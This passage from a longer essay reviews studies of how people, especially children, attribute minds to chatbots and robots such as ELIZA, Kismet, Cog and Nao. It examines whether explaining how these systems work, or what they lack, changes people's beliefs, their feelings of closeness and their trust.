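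Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam told 99% Invisible that the story always sounded arrogant to her, because her father treated it as evidence of the secretary's stupidity and missed how much she needed somewhere to put her feelings. The podcast's producer, Delaney Hall, thinks that ELIZA's users may have been playing more than they were being fooled. This would fit Walton's account of make-believe and explain what the psychologist Sherry Turkle noticed when she studied ELIZA's users. Some tried to expose the program as a mere machine, but many more helped it seem intelligent by avoiding remarks that would confuse it. To do this well, a user needs some idea of how the program works, so a little knowledge of the mechanism can make the illusion last longer.

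A listener's comment on the podcast's website is one of the few first-hand descriptions of what this felt like. In 1983 the listener, then a schoolchild typing in games from a book of computer programs, found ELIZA on a classroom computer. Part of the child knew that somebody had programmed it, but it still felt as if the computer understood. After a few days the program disappeared, "and I got kinda sad". An anonymous memory from more than thirty years earlier proves very little, but it describes how the user felt, which we can only guess in the secretary's case.

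### Why Hofstadter called the effect ineradicable

In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the ELIZA effect "ineradicable". His simplest example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". Hardly anyone thinks the machine is grateful, because it is easy to see how a fixed phrase could appear at the right moment. He argued that people get confused as soon as a program is slightly more complicated.

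Part of the reason is that words carry associations. *Artificial Dreams* (Ekbia, 2008) describes a program that manipulated terms from American football. Collins, who wrote it, knew that it contained nothing like players moving around a field, and he presumably expected his readers to know this too. But the terms evoked such strong imagery that readers couldn't ignore it, and they wanted to believe that the program was "seeing" a game. If Collins had replaced every football term with a meaningless code, the program would have run exactly as before, but readers would not have pictured a game.

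Hofstadter also had experts in mind. Many of his examples come from AI research, where people who could read the code still overestimated how much programs understood, and the same mistake came back in subtler forms with each new kind of program. If he is right, knowing how one program works doesn't stop people from overestimating the next one.

"Ineradicable" is still stronger than his examples justify. People can make the same mistake with every new program and yet stop making it about a particular program once somebody explains how that program works. Readers who have followed "You are very helpful" through the three steps above will probably never find that reply impressive again, just as Weizenbaum predicted. Nobody can give a chatbot user the same kind of explanation today. Next-token prediction involves billions of numbers, so an account of it doesn't show exactly where each word of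 a reply came from, as ELIZA's rules do, and the user never thinks "I could have written that". Hofstadter's argument is also about belief, not attachment.

### Children meet Kismet and Cog

In the summer of 2001, Turkle and colleagues at MIT set out to test what Weizenbaum had noticed by accident. They introduced sixty children to one of two robots, Kismet or Cog, although a few children met both. Kismet was a head on a platform, with doll's eyes, folded-paper ears and lips of red rubber tubing. Its designers modelled it on a baby too young to talk. It babbled, made faces and sometimes repeated a word. Cog was a large, silent upper body that turned towards people and copied their arm movements, though one arm was out of order throughout the study.

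Each child spent about twenty minutes alone with a robot, talked to a researcher about it, and then returned for a group session of about half an hour. The paper gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, but it also describes several who were 5, 6 or 7.

Both robots often malfunctioned, and the children made excuses for them. They decided Kismet was deaf, ill, shy, asleep or too young to understand. Chi, 6, was sure it was speaking Korean, a language he didn't know. Jonathan, 8, had two older brothers who beat him up, and when Kismet stopped talking to him, he concluded that it liked his brothers better. A mechanical explanation didn't necessarily change how the children treated the robot. After a roboticist told Samantha, 6, that Kismet was having technical problems, she sang "Happy Birthday" to it, fed it a clay cake, asked whether the cake was good, and answered "Yep!" for it.

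Eugene, 8, who loved Lego and arrived with questions for the engineers, got a fuller explanation. While Kismet was temporarily broken, a roboticist told him how it worked, and he was surprised to hear that its parts were made and not grown. He then said that Kismet wasn't broken but sleeping with its eyes open, "just like my dad does". Later he repeatedly tried to get it to say "I love you", and looked close to tears until he decided that it had.

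The most systematic attempt to explain a robot involved Cog. Brian Scassellati, its chief developer, thought it wrong to let children go home believing that Cog was a living creature. After thirty children had played with it, he showed them the computers that ran it and the monitors displaying its camera images, and answered their questions. Then he let them switch off Cog's automatic behaviour and control its movements themselves. The researchers expected this to change how the children saw Cog, but Turkle and colleagues reported that it had "very little visible effect". Most children still treated Cog as something "sort of alive" that could be their friend.

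The main example is nine-year-old Blair. Before the demonstration, she said Cog was alive because it moved on its own. She then watched its camera display, correctly worked out that Cog was looking at her because of her bright shirt, and steered it from a computer. Afterwards, she still said it was alive. When a researcher gently pointed out that she had moved it herself this time, Blair replied that it had felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". She also thought that losing an arm had hurt Cog's feelings.

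Blair had evidently understood part of the explanation. The researchers compare it to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. She may find this interesting and believe it, but it gives her no reason to stop being friends. The comparison, which resembles the neurologist's account of a toothache, works up to a point. But the child is right to keep her view of her friend because he does have feelings, and nobody had comparable grounds for thinking that Cog did.

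### What the study leaves open

Turkle and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and qualitative, and do not claim to have run an experiment. They had no control group. Every child who met Cog was supposed to get the demonstration, so the study cannot show what the children would have said after just playing with Cog for longer. They might have grown much more convinced that it was alive, in which case the demonstration limited that belief. The paper reports no scores from before and after, and no count of the children who changed their minds, so "most" is the researchers' impression from recordings and interviews. Breazeal and Scassellati had built the robots, and Turkle, who was drawn to Cog herself, had been writing about children's bonds with machines for twenty years, although the result did surprise them.

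The children were also volunteers. Their families had answered an invitation to a study of what children think about robots, and Eugene was probably not the only child who arrived hoping to befriend one. The adults encouraged this hope. When a girl named Jazmyn said that the next version of Cog should be able to dance, Scassellati asked whether it should dance for her or with her, and then whether she wanted to dance with it. These questions, though natural to ask a nine-year-old, invited her to treat the robot as a partner.

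Some of what the children said may have been pretence. A six-year-old who feeds a robot clay cake and answers for it is doing what children do with dolls, and they generally know that dolls can't eat. Other children seem to have been sincere, and Eugene's near-tears are hard to explain as part of a game. But the study could not distinguish pretence from sincerity, and it matters which is more common, because a child who is pretending has no mistaken belief for a lesson to correct.

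The paper also gives two different accounts of how the children received the explanation. In one, nearly all of them were uninterested in the mechanism, "to the point of unwilling", while in the other they found the explanation interesting and some found it compelling. If the children ignored the explanation, we can learn little from them about the effects of understanding. The researchers don't report testing what the children had learned. In a note, they mention a few children who had treated the robots as objects to figure out from the beginning, and say the demonstration confirmed this view. This suggests that children took from the explanation whatever suited the attitude they already had.

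A single visit also can't show the kind of attachment that worries people about chatbots. The children hugged and kissed the robots and were sad to leave, but they had spent less than an hour with them, and nobody checked whether they missed the robots a week later. The children's beliefs about the robots are a poor guide to attachment anyway, as two older boys show. Steven, 13, was very engaged with Cog and thought it was trying to say hi, but he said it could be "a friend but not a good friend" because it had no strong emotions. His friend Philip, 12, agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak".

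Finally, Scassellati explained the mechanisms by which Cog saw and moved, but the paper doesn't describe him telling the children that Cog had no feelings and couldn't like them back. A child could understand everything he showed her and still think Cog enjoyed her company, since a camera display doesn't obviously show whether a robot can enjoy anything. Later controlled experiments in which researchers told children directly what a robot lacks produced different results.

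## Experiments that told children what a robot lacks

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of telling children that a robot has no feelings, rather than explaining its cameras and computers. They ran the study at six Dutch primary schools and, unlike the Cog debriefing, included a control group. They analysed the answers of 144 children aged 8 and 9, each of whom spent about twelve minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that talks, gestures and dances. They excluded nine others who had taken a philosophy course on social robots the week before and probably knew more about the subject than the other children.

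The robot Nao asked for each child's name and favourite colour, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a short fairy tale and danced. It said the same things to every child. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted fourteen times. For a random half of the children, she explained what Nao lacked. After the question about colours, she said that robots "don't have favorite things", because machines don't like or dislike anything. When Nao mentioned that people are happy when they win a match, she said that robots consist of plastic and wires and can't be happy or sad. The other children heard remarks nearly identical in length about unrelated things, such as how many colours there are or which creatures appear in fairy tales.

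Some of the interruptions were demonstrations. When Nao asked the child to choose between two foods, the experimenter suggested answering "pizza", and Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer held only sentences about fries and pancakes. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on as if nothing had happened.

Following a script, the experimenter told the children that robots don't want anything, but a few minutes later she explained that "Nao wanted to point to you" and didn't know they were somewhere else. Dennett would have expected this, since talking about what the robot wanted and knew is the shortest way to describe what it did. She also told the children that the computer inside the robot determined everything it did. This wasn't quite true, because a research assistant was operating Nao from a distance, which most of the children didn't notice.

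### How far each answer moved

A second assistant then interviewed each child, who rated statements about Nao from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The table gives the average ratings, and its last column shows each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the children's answers varied.

| What the children rated | Told what Nao lacks | Control group | Gap in standard deviations |
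|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (thinks for itself, can be happy and angry) | 1.60 | 3.53 | 3.0 |
| Anthropomorphism, second scale (a kind of person, not fake) | 2.22 | 3.53 | 2.1 |
| Being alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.3 |
| Similarity to the child | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.2 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.6 |
| Feeling of being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.4 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.2 |

The closeness scores had standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.63 in the two groups, which give a pooled value of √((0.82² + 0.63²) / 2) = 0.73. The gap of 0.14 points is therefore 0.14 / 0.73, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 1.93 / 0.65 = 3.0 for the first anthropomorphism scale and 0.44 / 0.76 = 0.6 for trust.

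If one child were picked at random from each group and the ratings followed a bell curve, the child who had heard what Nao lacks would give the lower anthropomorphism rating about 98 times in 100, the lower trust rating about 66 times, and the lower closeness rating about 55 times. If the groups did not differ, each figure would be 50. Closeness was the only outcome in the table without a statistically significant difference.

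The gap of three standard deviations partly reflects how well the children remembered what they had been told. One statement on that scale was "Nao can think for itself", and the experimenter had told half of the children, in nearly the same words, that it can't. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this problem and included the second scale as a check, but it has the statement "Nao is like a machine", which the experimenter had also more or less covered. The two groups differed much less, by 0.6 standard deviations, on a broader question that had the children place Nao on a nine-point line between a drawing of two people and a picture of a laptop. Even the children who had been told about Nao's limits put it at 6.0 on average, nearer to the middle of the line than to the laptop.

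Children this age may also say what they think an adult wants to hear. The researchers considered this unlikely because none of their questions had an obviously desirable answer. But a child who has just heard one adult insist that Nao "doesn't feel anything" can probably guess the expected answer when another adult asks whether Nao can be happy. The children had less of a hint about whether to call Nao a friend, so their closeness ratings may be more sincere.

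To measure the fall in trust, researchers asked children whether Nao was honest and trustworthy and whether it could keep one of their secrets. This differs from trust in a chatbot's answers. The researchers did not test whether children would believe Nao when it was wrong, so the result has little bearing on overtrust. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of this research, reports that children's trust in robots compared with people varies with how researchers measure it.

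Van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt Nao was hiding something, because it had never mentioned the limitations that the experimenter kept pointing out. Trust ratings also varied much more among the children who heard about those limitations, with a standard deviation of 0.94 against 0.53. The average may therefore combine many children who trusted Nao as much as ever with some who trusted it a lot less.

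### Whether closeness really stayed the same

Van Straten and colleagues concluded that children's feelings of friendship with the robot don't depend on how they perceive it. They point out that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters, favourite objects and imaginary companions. This is plausible. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, a study of young children with a different robot, similarly found that the children generally felt about as close to the robot as to a pet or a favourite toy, and didn't confuse it with a human.

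However, the Dutch experiment was too small to show that closeness stayed the same. The researchers had worked out in advance how many children they needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An approximate formula for this is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of children in each group and d is the gap in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 children per group, almost the same as the 64 that the researchers aimed for. With d = 0.2, it gives about 390 per group, and they had 72. If the information really does reduce closeness by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

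The ratings are compatible with a change in closeness ranging from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1 on the five-point scale, and with a fall in trust of 0.2 to 0.7 points. A fall of 0.3 is within both ranges, and the researchers don't report testing whether trust fell more than closeness. The evidence is stronger that closeness changed much less than the children's stated beliefs about the robot. The largest fall in closeness that fits the data is about half a standard deviation, compared with gaps of one to three standard deviations for being alive, similarity and anthropomorphism.

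Van Straten's doctoral thesis, *The next best friend?* (2021), concludes more cautiously that such information can to some extent change how children perceive and relate to a robot, but does not prevent relationships altogether. In a University of Amsterdam announcement of the thesis, she presented this as fairly good news, because if children can befriend a robot while knowing its limits, a hospital could use one to keep a child company without deceiving the child.

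### When the robot gave the information

In a larger experiment from the same research school, reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine and lacked human capacities, or didn't. The children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

If the groups were similar in size, each had about 138 children. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a difference must be at least roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so closeness probably fell by at least that much. A fall of that size would also fit the 2020 results, and the two experiments may well have measured the same modest effect, which only the larger one had enough children to detect.

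The effect may also depend on who tells the children. In 2020, van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter do it because children find an adult more credible than a robot, and because a robot that describes its own limits seems self-aware. Both reasons suggest that the effect would be weaker if the robot gave the information. But a child might take "I can't feel anything" personally when the robot she is playing with says it, much as she would if a classmate told her he didn't make friends. She would then feel less close to the robot because she felt rejected, regardless of what she had learned about robots. An experiment that gave children the same information from either an adult or the robot could separate these explanations.

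The 2023 experiment also included a mediation analysis, which tested whether the information reduced closeness by first lowering anthropomorphism. The analysis estimates how much the information lowers anthropomorphism (a) and how much closeness differs per point of anthropomorphism among children who got the same information (b). The product a × b is the part of the effect that goes through anthropomorphism. If the information lowered anthropomorphism by one point, and each point was associated with 0.2 points more closeness, this part would be a 0.2-point fall in closeness.

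*Transparent robots* found that anthropomorphism mediated the effect on both closeness and trust, while seeing the robot as less similar to oneself mediated only the effect on closeness. This is the best support in these experiments for the argument that knowledge weakens the bond by removing a belief.

The second step is less secure than the first because the researchers could randomly choose which children got the information, but not which children anthropomorphized the robot. A boy who had a wonderful time might say both that the robot has feelings and that it is his friend, without either opinion causing the other. In the analysis, his answers would still count as evidence that one leads to the other.

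### Machinery and missing capacities

Van Straten and colleagues changed children's beliefs about a robot, which earlier researchers mostly hadn't done. They attribute this mainly to telling children which mental capacities the robot lacked, whereas earlier studies told children about a robot's machinery or its status as a machine. If a child thinks that a robot likes her, being told that it can't like anyone directly contradicts her belief. Being told that it runs on a computer contradicts her belief only if she also assumes that nothing that runs on a computer can like anyone.

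In a 1999 study by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still credited it with feelings and free will. However, the children gave their views in group discussions, which Bumby and Dautenhahn thought might have influenced the results. One confident child who says the robot is sad can easily persuade the others.

The other example is weaker. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, introduced 22 children aged 3 to 7 to a fluffy robot called Tega. They told half of the children about their "new friend" and said "You two are going to play a game together". The others heard "You are going to play a game with it". The researchers didn't explain to either group how the robot worked, so the study tested only the effect of wording. The two groups answered questions about the robot similarly,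 but with eleven children in each, the researchers could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

The two groups differed in where they looked on a few measures, but not in a consistent direction. Children who had heard the machine wording looked at Tega more while they viewed funny pictures together, and less during one of its turns in a sorting game. Kory Westlund and colleagues offer an explanation for each difference, but they compared so many behaviours that some differences may be due to chance. The two groups gave similar answers to questions about Tega. About 84% of the children said that a person had made it, and 94% said that it could be their friend. Most also thought a person could own it, although one child objected that we "must share it". These children already knew that Tega was an artefact, and evidently saw no conflict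 between that and friendship.

The 2020 experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning about the robot's machinery from the effect of learning what it can't do, though the distinction is sensible. The first ten of the experimenter's fourteen interruptions mention computers, machines or wires, usually as the reason Nao can't do something. The children therefore heard about the machinery and the missing capacities together, and they also saw the demonstrations with the pizza and the turned robot. Any of these could have changed their minds. The researchers also used finer rating scales than the earlier studies, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. A proper test of their explanation would compare children who hear only about the machinery with children who hear only about the missing capacities.

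A later experiment suggests that facts about how a robot works can change children's beliefs about it. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot that a person was operating, and the researchers let some of them know about the operator. Those children thought the robot was less autonomous and less humanlike than the others did, but they didn't feel detectably less close to it or trust it detectably less. This may be reasonable, because a child who knows that a woman is choosing the robot's words is in a sense talking to her. The experiment was also only slightly larger than the one in 2020, so it too could have missed a small effect.

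Direct statements about capacities have another drawback as a test of what *understanding* does. When an adult says that Nao can't feel anything, a child may accept it because adults are usually right about such things. She could repeat it in the interview without being able to say why it is true. The experimenter did give some reasons, but "plastic and wires" isn't a very good one, since a philosopher could accept that a robot is made of these and still think it could have feelings. The experiments therefore show what happens when children hear from a trusted adult, or from the robot, that it has no mind. Children who had worked this out for themselves might react differently.

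### Choosing a friend from a description

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, separated the capacities that the Dutch researchers had combined. They showed American children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four Nao robots that looked the same except for their colour. They told the children that one robot could understand, remember and make choices; another could feel happiness, sadness and love; a third could feel hunger and pain; and the fourth could do none of these things. The children then rated how much they would like to be friends with each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

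In the first study, with 95 children, the robot without a mind scored 1.19, and the others scored between 2.17 and 2.38. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi then ran a replication, having registered their methods in advance. They also spelled out what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. The gaps narrowed, but the robot without a mind still scored lowest, at 1.27, compared with 2.03 for the thinking robot, 1.98 for the one with emotions and 1.75 for the one with bodily feelings.

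These gaps, of about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations in the replication, are larger than the gap in closeness in the 2020 experiment, but these children were comparing four strangers side by side and had never played with any of them. The description of the robot without a mind also said that it "cannot do any of the things that you can do", so a seven-year-old might reasonably turn it down because it sounds boring. Nao, by contrast, had just told the Dutch children a story and danced for them, and an adult's remarks about its inner life didn't undo the effect of that experience.

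The result most relevant to chatbots is that the robot with thoughts but no feelings was as popular as the robot with feelings but no thoughts. The children had heard that the thinking robot "cannot feel things in its heart", and they still wanted to be friends with it. Telling a child that a chatbot has no emotions may therefore do little to put her off if she believes it understands her.

Telling a child that a chatbot has no feelings may do even less to change her trust in its answers. In a third study by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, two robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, and children chose which one to believe. From about seven and a half, they tended to believe the thinking robot over the one with emotions. A lesson meant to make children more careful with a chatbot's facts would need to explain how it gets facts wrong, and could leave out its feelings.

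### From Nao to chatbots and adults

Some of what the experimenter told the Dutch children about Nao would be false of a modern chatbot. She said that Nao couldn't come up with riddles or react when a child said whatever came to mind, but a chatbot based on a language model can do both. The pizza demonstration would backfire because the chatbot could talk about pizza. Few people would dispute the claim that Nao feels nothing, but the same claim is contested for language models. We can't tell from these experiments whether demonstrations better suited to a chatbot would work.

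The Dutch children also got a very intensive lesson, with an adult in the room interrupting fourteen times in twelve minutes, or about once every 50 seconds. Few chatbot users would put up with that for long. If reminders at that rate reduced closeness by only about 0.2 standard deviations, occasional ones would probably reduce it less, unless reminders are much more effective when they come from the chatbot itself.

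Adults may also have less to unlearn. Children in the control group on average rated Nao near the middle of the scale for being alive and somewhat above it for having thoughts and feelings, which left plenty of room for an adult to lower those ratings. The nurse on the night bus already thinks her chatbot feels nothing, so she would start roughly where the Dutch children ended up after their lesson, and the same lesson could hardly change her beliefs further. Those children still rated their closeness to Nao at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

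Nao's body also makes the comparison harder. Van Straten told the University of Amsterdam that cute, humanlike robots may encourage children to think of them as friends, and that more mechanical-looking ones might have a different effect. By that reasoning, a text-only chatbot should be easier to see as a machine. But it talks far better than Nao and can keep a conversation going for months. The Dutch children also heard about the robot's limits while they were still getting to know it, before they had formed much of a bond.

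## Experiments that explained language models to adults

The Dutch children were told what a robot lacks, but the most similar experiment with adults explained how language models work and left people to draw their own conclusions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. The participants had no background in computer science and rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or very limited.

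### Machines, tools or companions

The three videos, each under five minutes long, had the same narrator and gave the same facts about how much text the models learn from. The rest of each video followed one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how models use probabilities to predict the next word. Its example was "My favorite summer activity is going to the", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains". Viewers who understood this could have answered the Searchlight Institute's question about what ChatGPT does.

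The tool video covered what language models are good for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator said that talking to a language model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by calling the models "social and intelligent beings". Chen and colleagues modelled these claims on real publicity, including the website of Replika, a companion chatbot.

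Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers grouped the 40 things into three categories based on which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive (such as reasoning and remembering) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
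| Emotional (such as having intentions and being self-aware) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (bodily states) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings, even when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the narrator had mentioned. The machine video had no detectable effect. People who saw no video gave an average rating of 2.44. The three video groups together averaged 2.51 and the companion group averaged 2.76, so the machine and tool groups must have averaged about (3 × 2.51 − 2.76) / 2 = 2.39. That is 0.05 lower than the no-video group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the experiment could have missed a fall of a quarter of a point, but not a large one.

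The machine video made people feel more positive about language models in general, the opposite of what the argument for teaching would predict. On a scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", its viewers averaged 4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video, a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. They were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). However, people can feel positive about a technology without being attached to it.

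*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) proposes reframing conversational AI to prevent psychological harms, including emotional dependence. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this idea some support, since people who heard that language models are companions credited them with more of a mind. However, the group that heard they are tools trusted the models' output more than the companion group did (4.77 against 4.31). Encouraging people to think of chatbots as tools might therefore reduce psychological harms but slightly increase trust in the chatbots' output, which is a problem to the extent that the trust is undeserved.

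### Little room to fall

The machine video could hardly have lowered the emotional ratings, because they averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. Most people must have given most of these capacities the lowest rating. Because of this floor effect, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the video would lower the ratings of people who attribute more emotion to language models.

A floor effect can't explain the result for the cognitive ratings, which averaged about 4.5 and had plenty of room to fall. But the video gave viewers little reason to lower them. The cognitive capacities included "doing computations", and hearing that a language model calculates a probability for every word gives no reason to doubt that it can compute. Whether it "knows things" depends on what we mean by knowing, which an explanation of next-word prediction doesn't settle.

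A few people may also hold strong beliefs even when the average rating is near the bottom of the scale. Oxford's Uehiro blog describes a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. That figure needn't contradict the low ratings, since someone who answers 2 on a seven-point scale has attributed some degree of what is being rated. Frequent users were especially inclined to see human characteristics in the chatbot, according to the blog, but Chen and colleagues had few such users in their first experiment. Only 8% of their participants used ChatGPT more than twice a week, and 79% had never heard of Replika. The result might be different among the people a lesson is meant to protect, such as those who talk to a companion chatbot every night.

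The narrator of the machine video never said that language models have no feelings, whereas the experimenter in the Dutch study repeatedly told the children so. To explain the mechanism, the narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, suggested that perhaps they had "paid attention" to the word "favorite", and said that attention in language models "works similarly". This helps teach the idea, but a viewer could reasonably conclude that the model thinks a little like she does. The video also left out the later training on people's preferences, so it gave viewers no reason to discount a chatbot's praise.

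Viewers in this first experiment also didn't talk to a chatbot between the video and the ratings. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent text creates, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, which people can do while knowing that the cloud is water vapour. If the analogy is right, a lesson's effect should be measured when the learner is talking to a chatbot again, and a questionnaire filled in straight after a video could overstate the benefit.

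### Answers that contradicted themselves

In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica (they can). Each question appeared beside a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance using GPT-4o, so they knew which ones were wrong.

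Half of the responses gave the wrong answer. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One version of Theta's Port Royal response stated that diving was possible, then that the government had completely banned it, and then that several licensed companies offered dives.

The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how much people relied on Theta overall. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.1% of the time after the machine video and 75.8% of the time without a video. The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself:

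| Agreement with Theta | Consistent responses | Contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
| No video (calculated from the reported model) | about 84% | about 65% |
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |

The statistical model uses odds, the number of times people agreed for each time they disagreed. Without a video, a contradiction reduced the odds from about 5.3 to 1.9, or about a third of their starting value. After the machine video, it reduced them from 6.9 to 1.3, or about a fifth. Chen and colleagues had registered this analysis in advance, so the result is less likely to be a fluke found by searching the data. One plausible explanation is that people who have just learned that a model picks one word at a time are less surprised when a paragraph isn't coherent, and so less inclined to explain the problem away.

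This is the best evidence that a short explanation can change how adults use a language model, but it doesn't show that the video reduced overtrust. Contradictory responses in this experiment were right as often as consistent ones, so doubting them didn't make participants more accurate. Participants answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether or not Theta contradicted itself. This is slightly worse than guessing at random, presumably because the researchers picked questions with surprising answers. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%).

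Outside the laboratory, a contradiction usually means something is wrong, so noticing contradictions is a good habit. But a consistent wrong answer is more dangerous, because readers see no sign of the error. The machine video didn't appear to protect people against such answers. Its viewers accepted 87% of the consistent responses, half of which were false. To catch the false ones, they would have needed to check the facts elsewhere, which the experiment didn't ask them to do and the video didn't teach.

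Working with Theta may have taught some people more than the videos did. Participants answered the factual questions with Theta either before or after they rated the capacities of language models. Those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings in both the companion group (5.41 against 5.83) and the tool group (4.79 against 5.33). This fits Gendler's view that practice changes automatic reactions, although the ratings here are stated beliefs. The result is weak because the researchers hadn't specified the exact analysis in advance and found no reliable difference when they combined all the groups. The emotional ratings didn't change.

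People who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, but their ratings of the models' emotional capacities didn't predict agreement. Similarly, American children believed the robot that could think over the one that had feelings. Both findings make sense, because people go to a source of information for its knowledge rather than its emotions.

### Ten answers at once

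An explanation can also be a demonstration. ChatGPT and similar products normally show one reply, so users don't see that chance affects what the software writes. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested what happens when people see the variation. The study recruited 19 people at Harvard University, nearly all of them graduate students, and gave each person one of four questions. Everyone then saw, in varying order, a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, and another ten with the similarities highlighted in colour.

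After each display, the participants rated how human the responses seemed, using items from the Godspeed questionnaire, and how much they trusted the system. The trust questionnaire had five statements under the heading "personal attachment", including one about feeling a sense of loss if the system became unavailable. The number of answers made no statistically significant difference to the results of any questionnaire. But with 19 participants, the experiment could reliably have detected only a fairly large effect, and the students already had little tendency to see minds in nonhuman things. The attachment statements are also a poor measure of a bond, because three of the five are about using the system to make decisions and the participants had spent only a few minutes reading its answers.

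The interviews are more informative because they show people drawing opposite conclusions from the same demonstration. One participant saw a range of answers to a logic puzzle and decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another gave the answers to the same puzzle top marks for being lifelike because they were all different. A participant who had asked for advice about work and life reasoned that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the details. This is true, so showing people the randomness may not make a chatbot seem more mechanical.

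When the ten answers agreed, some participants trusted the model more. One concluded that the model must be very confident and might be drawing on a reliable database, a mistake that also appeared in the Searchlight Institute's survey. Another said they wouldn't need to check the main answer on Google if it stayed the same. Swoopes and colleagues warn that a model can produce the wrong answer more often than the right one.

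Their own logic puzzle is an example. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. Olive, also the youngest in her family, has a sister. The question was which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses in one display began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. A reader who went with the majority would have been wrong. The demonstration shows something true about how language models work, but people also need to know that agreement among the answers is only a rough guide to correctness.

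### Human-like and mechanical descriptions

Critics of how journalists and companies write about AI often recommend that they stop using words such as "thinks", "knows" and "decides" for machines, which is simpler than giving people lessons. If such words encourage people to see a mind in a language model, replacing them could teach readers a little about how the model works every time they read the news.

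An early test of this idea found almost no effect on trust. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, including a health diagnosis app and a drone, and described each in both human-like and mechanical terms. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described each way, and asked which product they would trust more. When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% of the time. The wording influenced participants who knew more about computers no more or less than the others.

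The results differed somewhat by product. For the two personal assistants, the products on the list most like a chatbot, people chose the human-like description about 56% of the time. Chance would not easily produce that result, but the preference was small and the products were imaginary. Some participants also wrote that they distrusted both options and picked the lesser evil, so choosing a product in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean trusting it.

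For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed US adults about AI between January and May 2026, before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The researchers wrote two versions with the same information but different language. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers analysed the answers of the 815 people who passed a reading test.

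Hou and colleagues compared the versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can provide evidence that something has no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot. For 12 of 13 outcomes, such as whether AI will replace doctors and who is to blame when it causes harm, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. For the other outcome, the data were inconclusive.

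A fifth group did change their opinions after reading unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing. The questionnaire could therefore detect a change after one sitting. The content of what people read about AI seems to affect their opinions much more than the use of human-like verbs.

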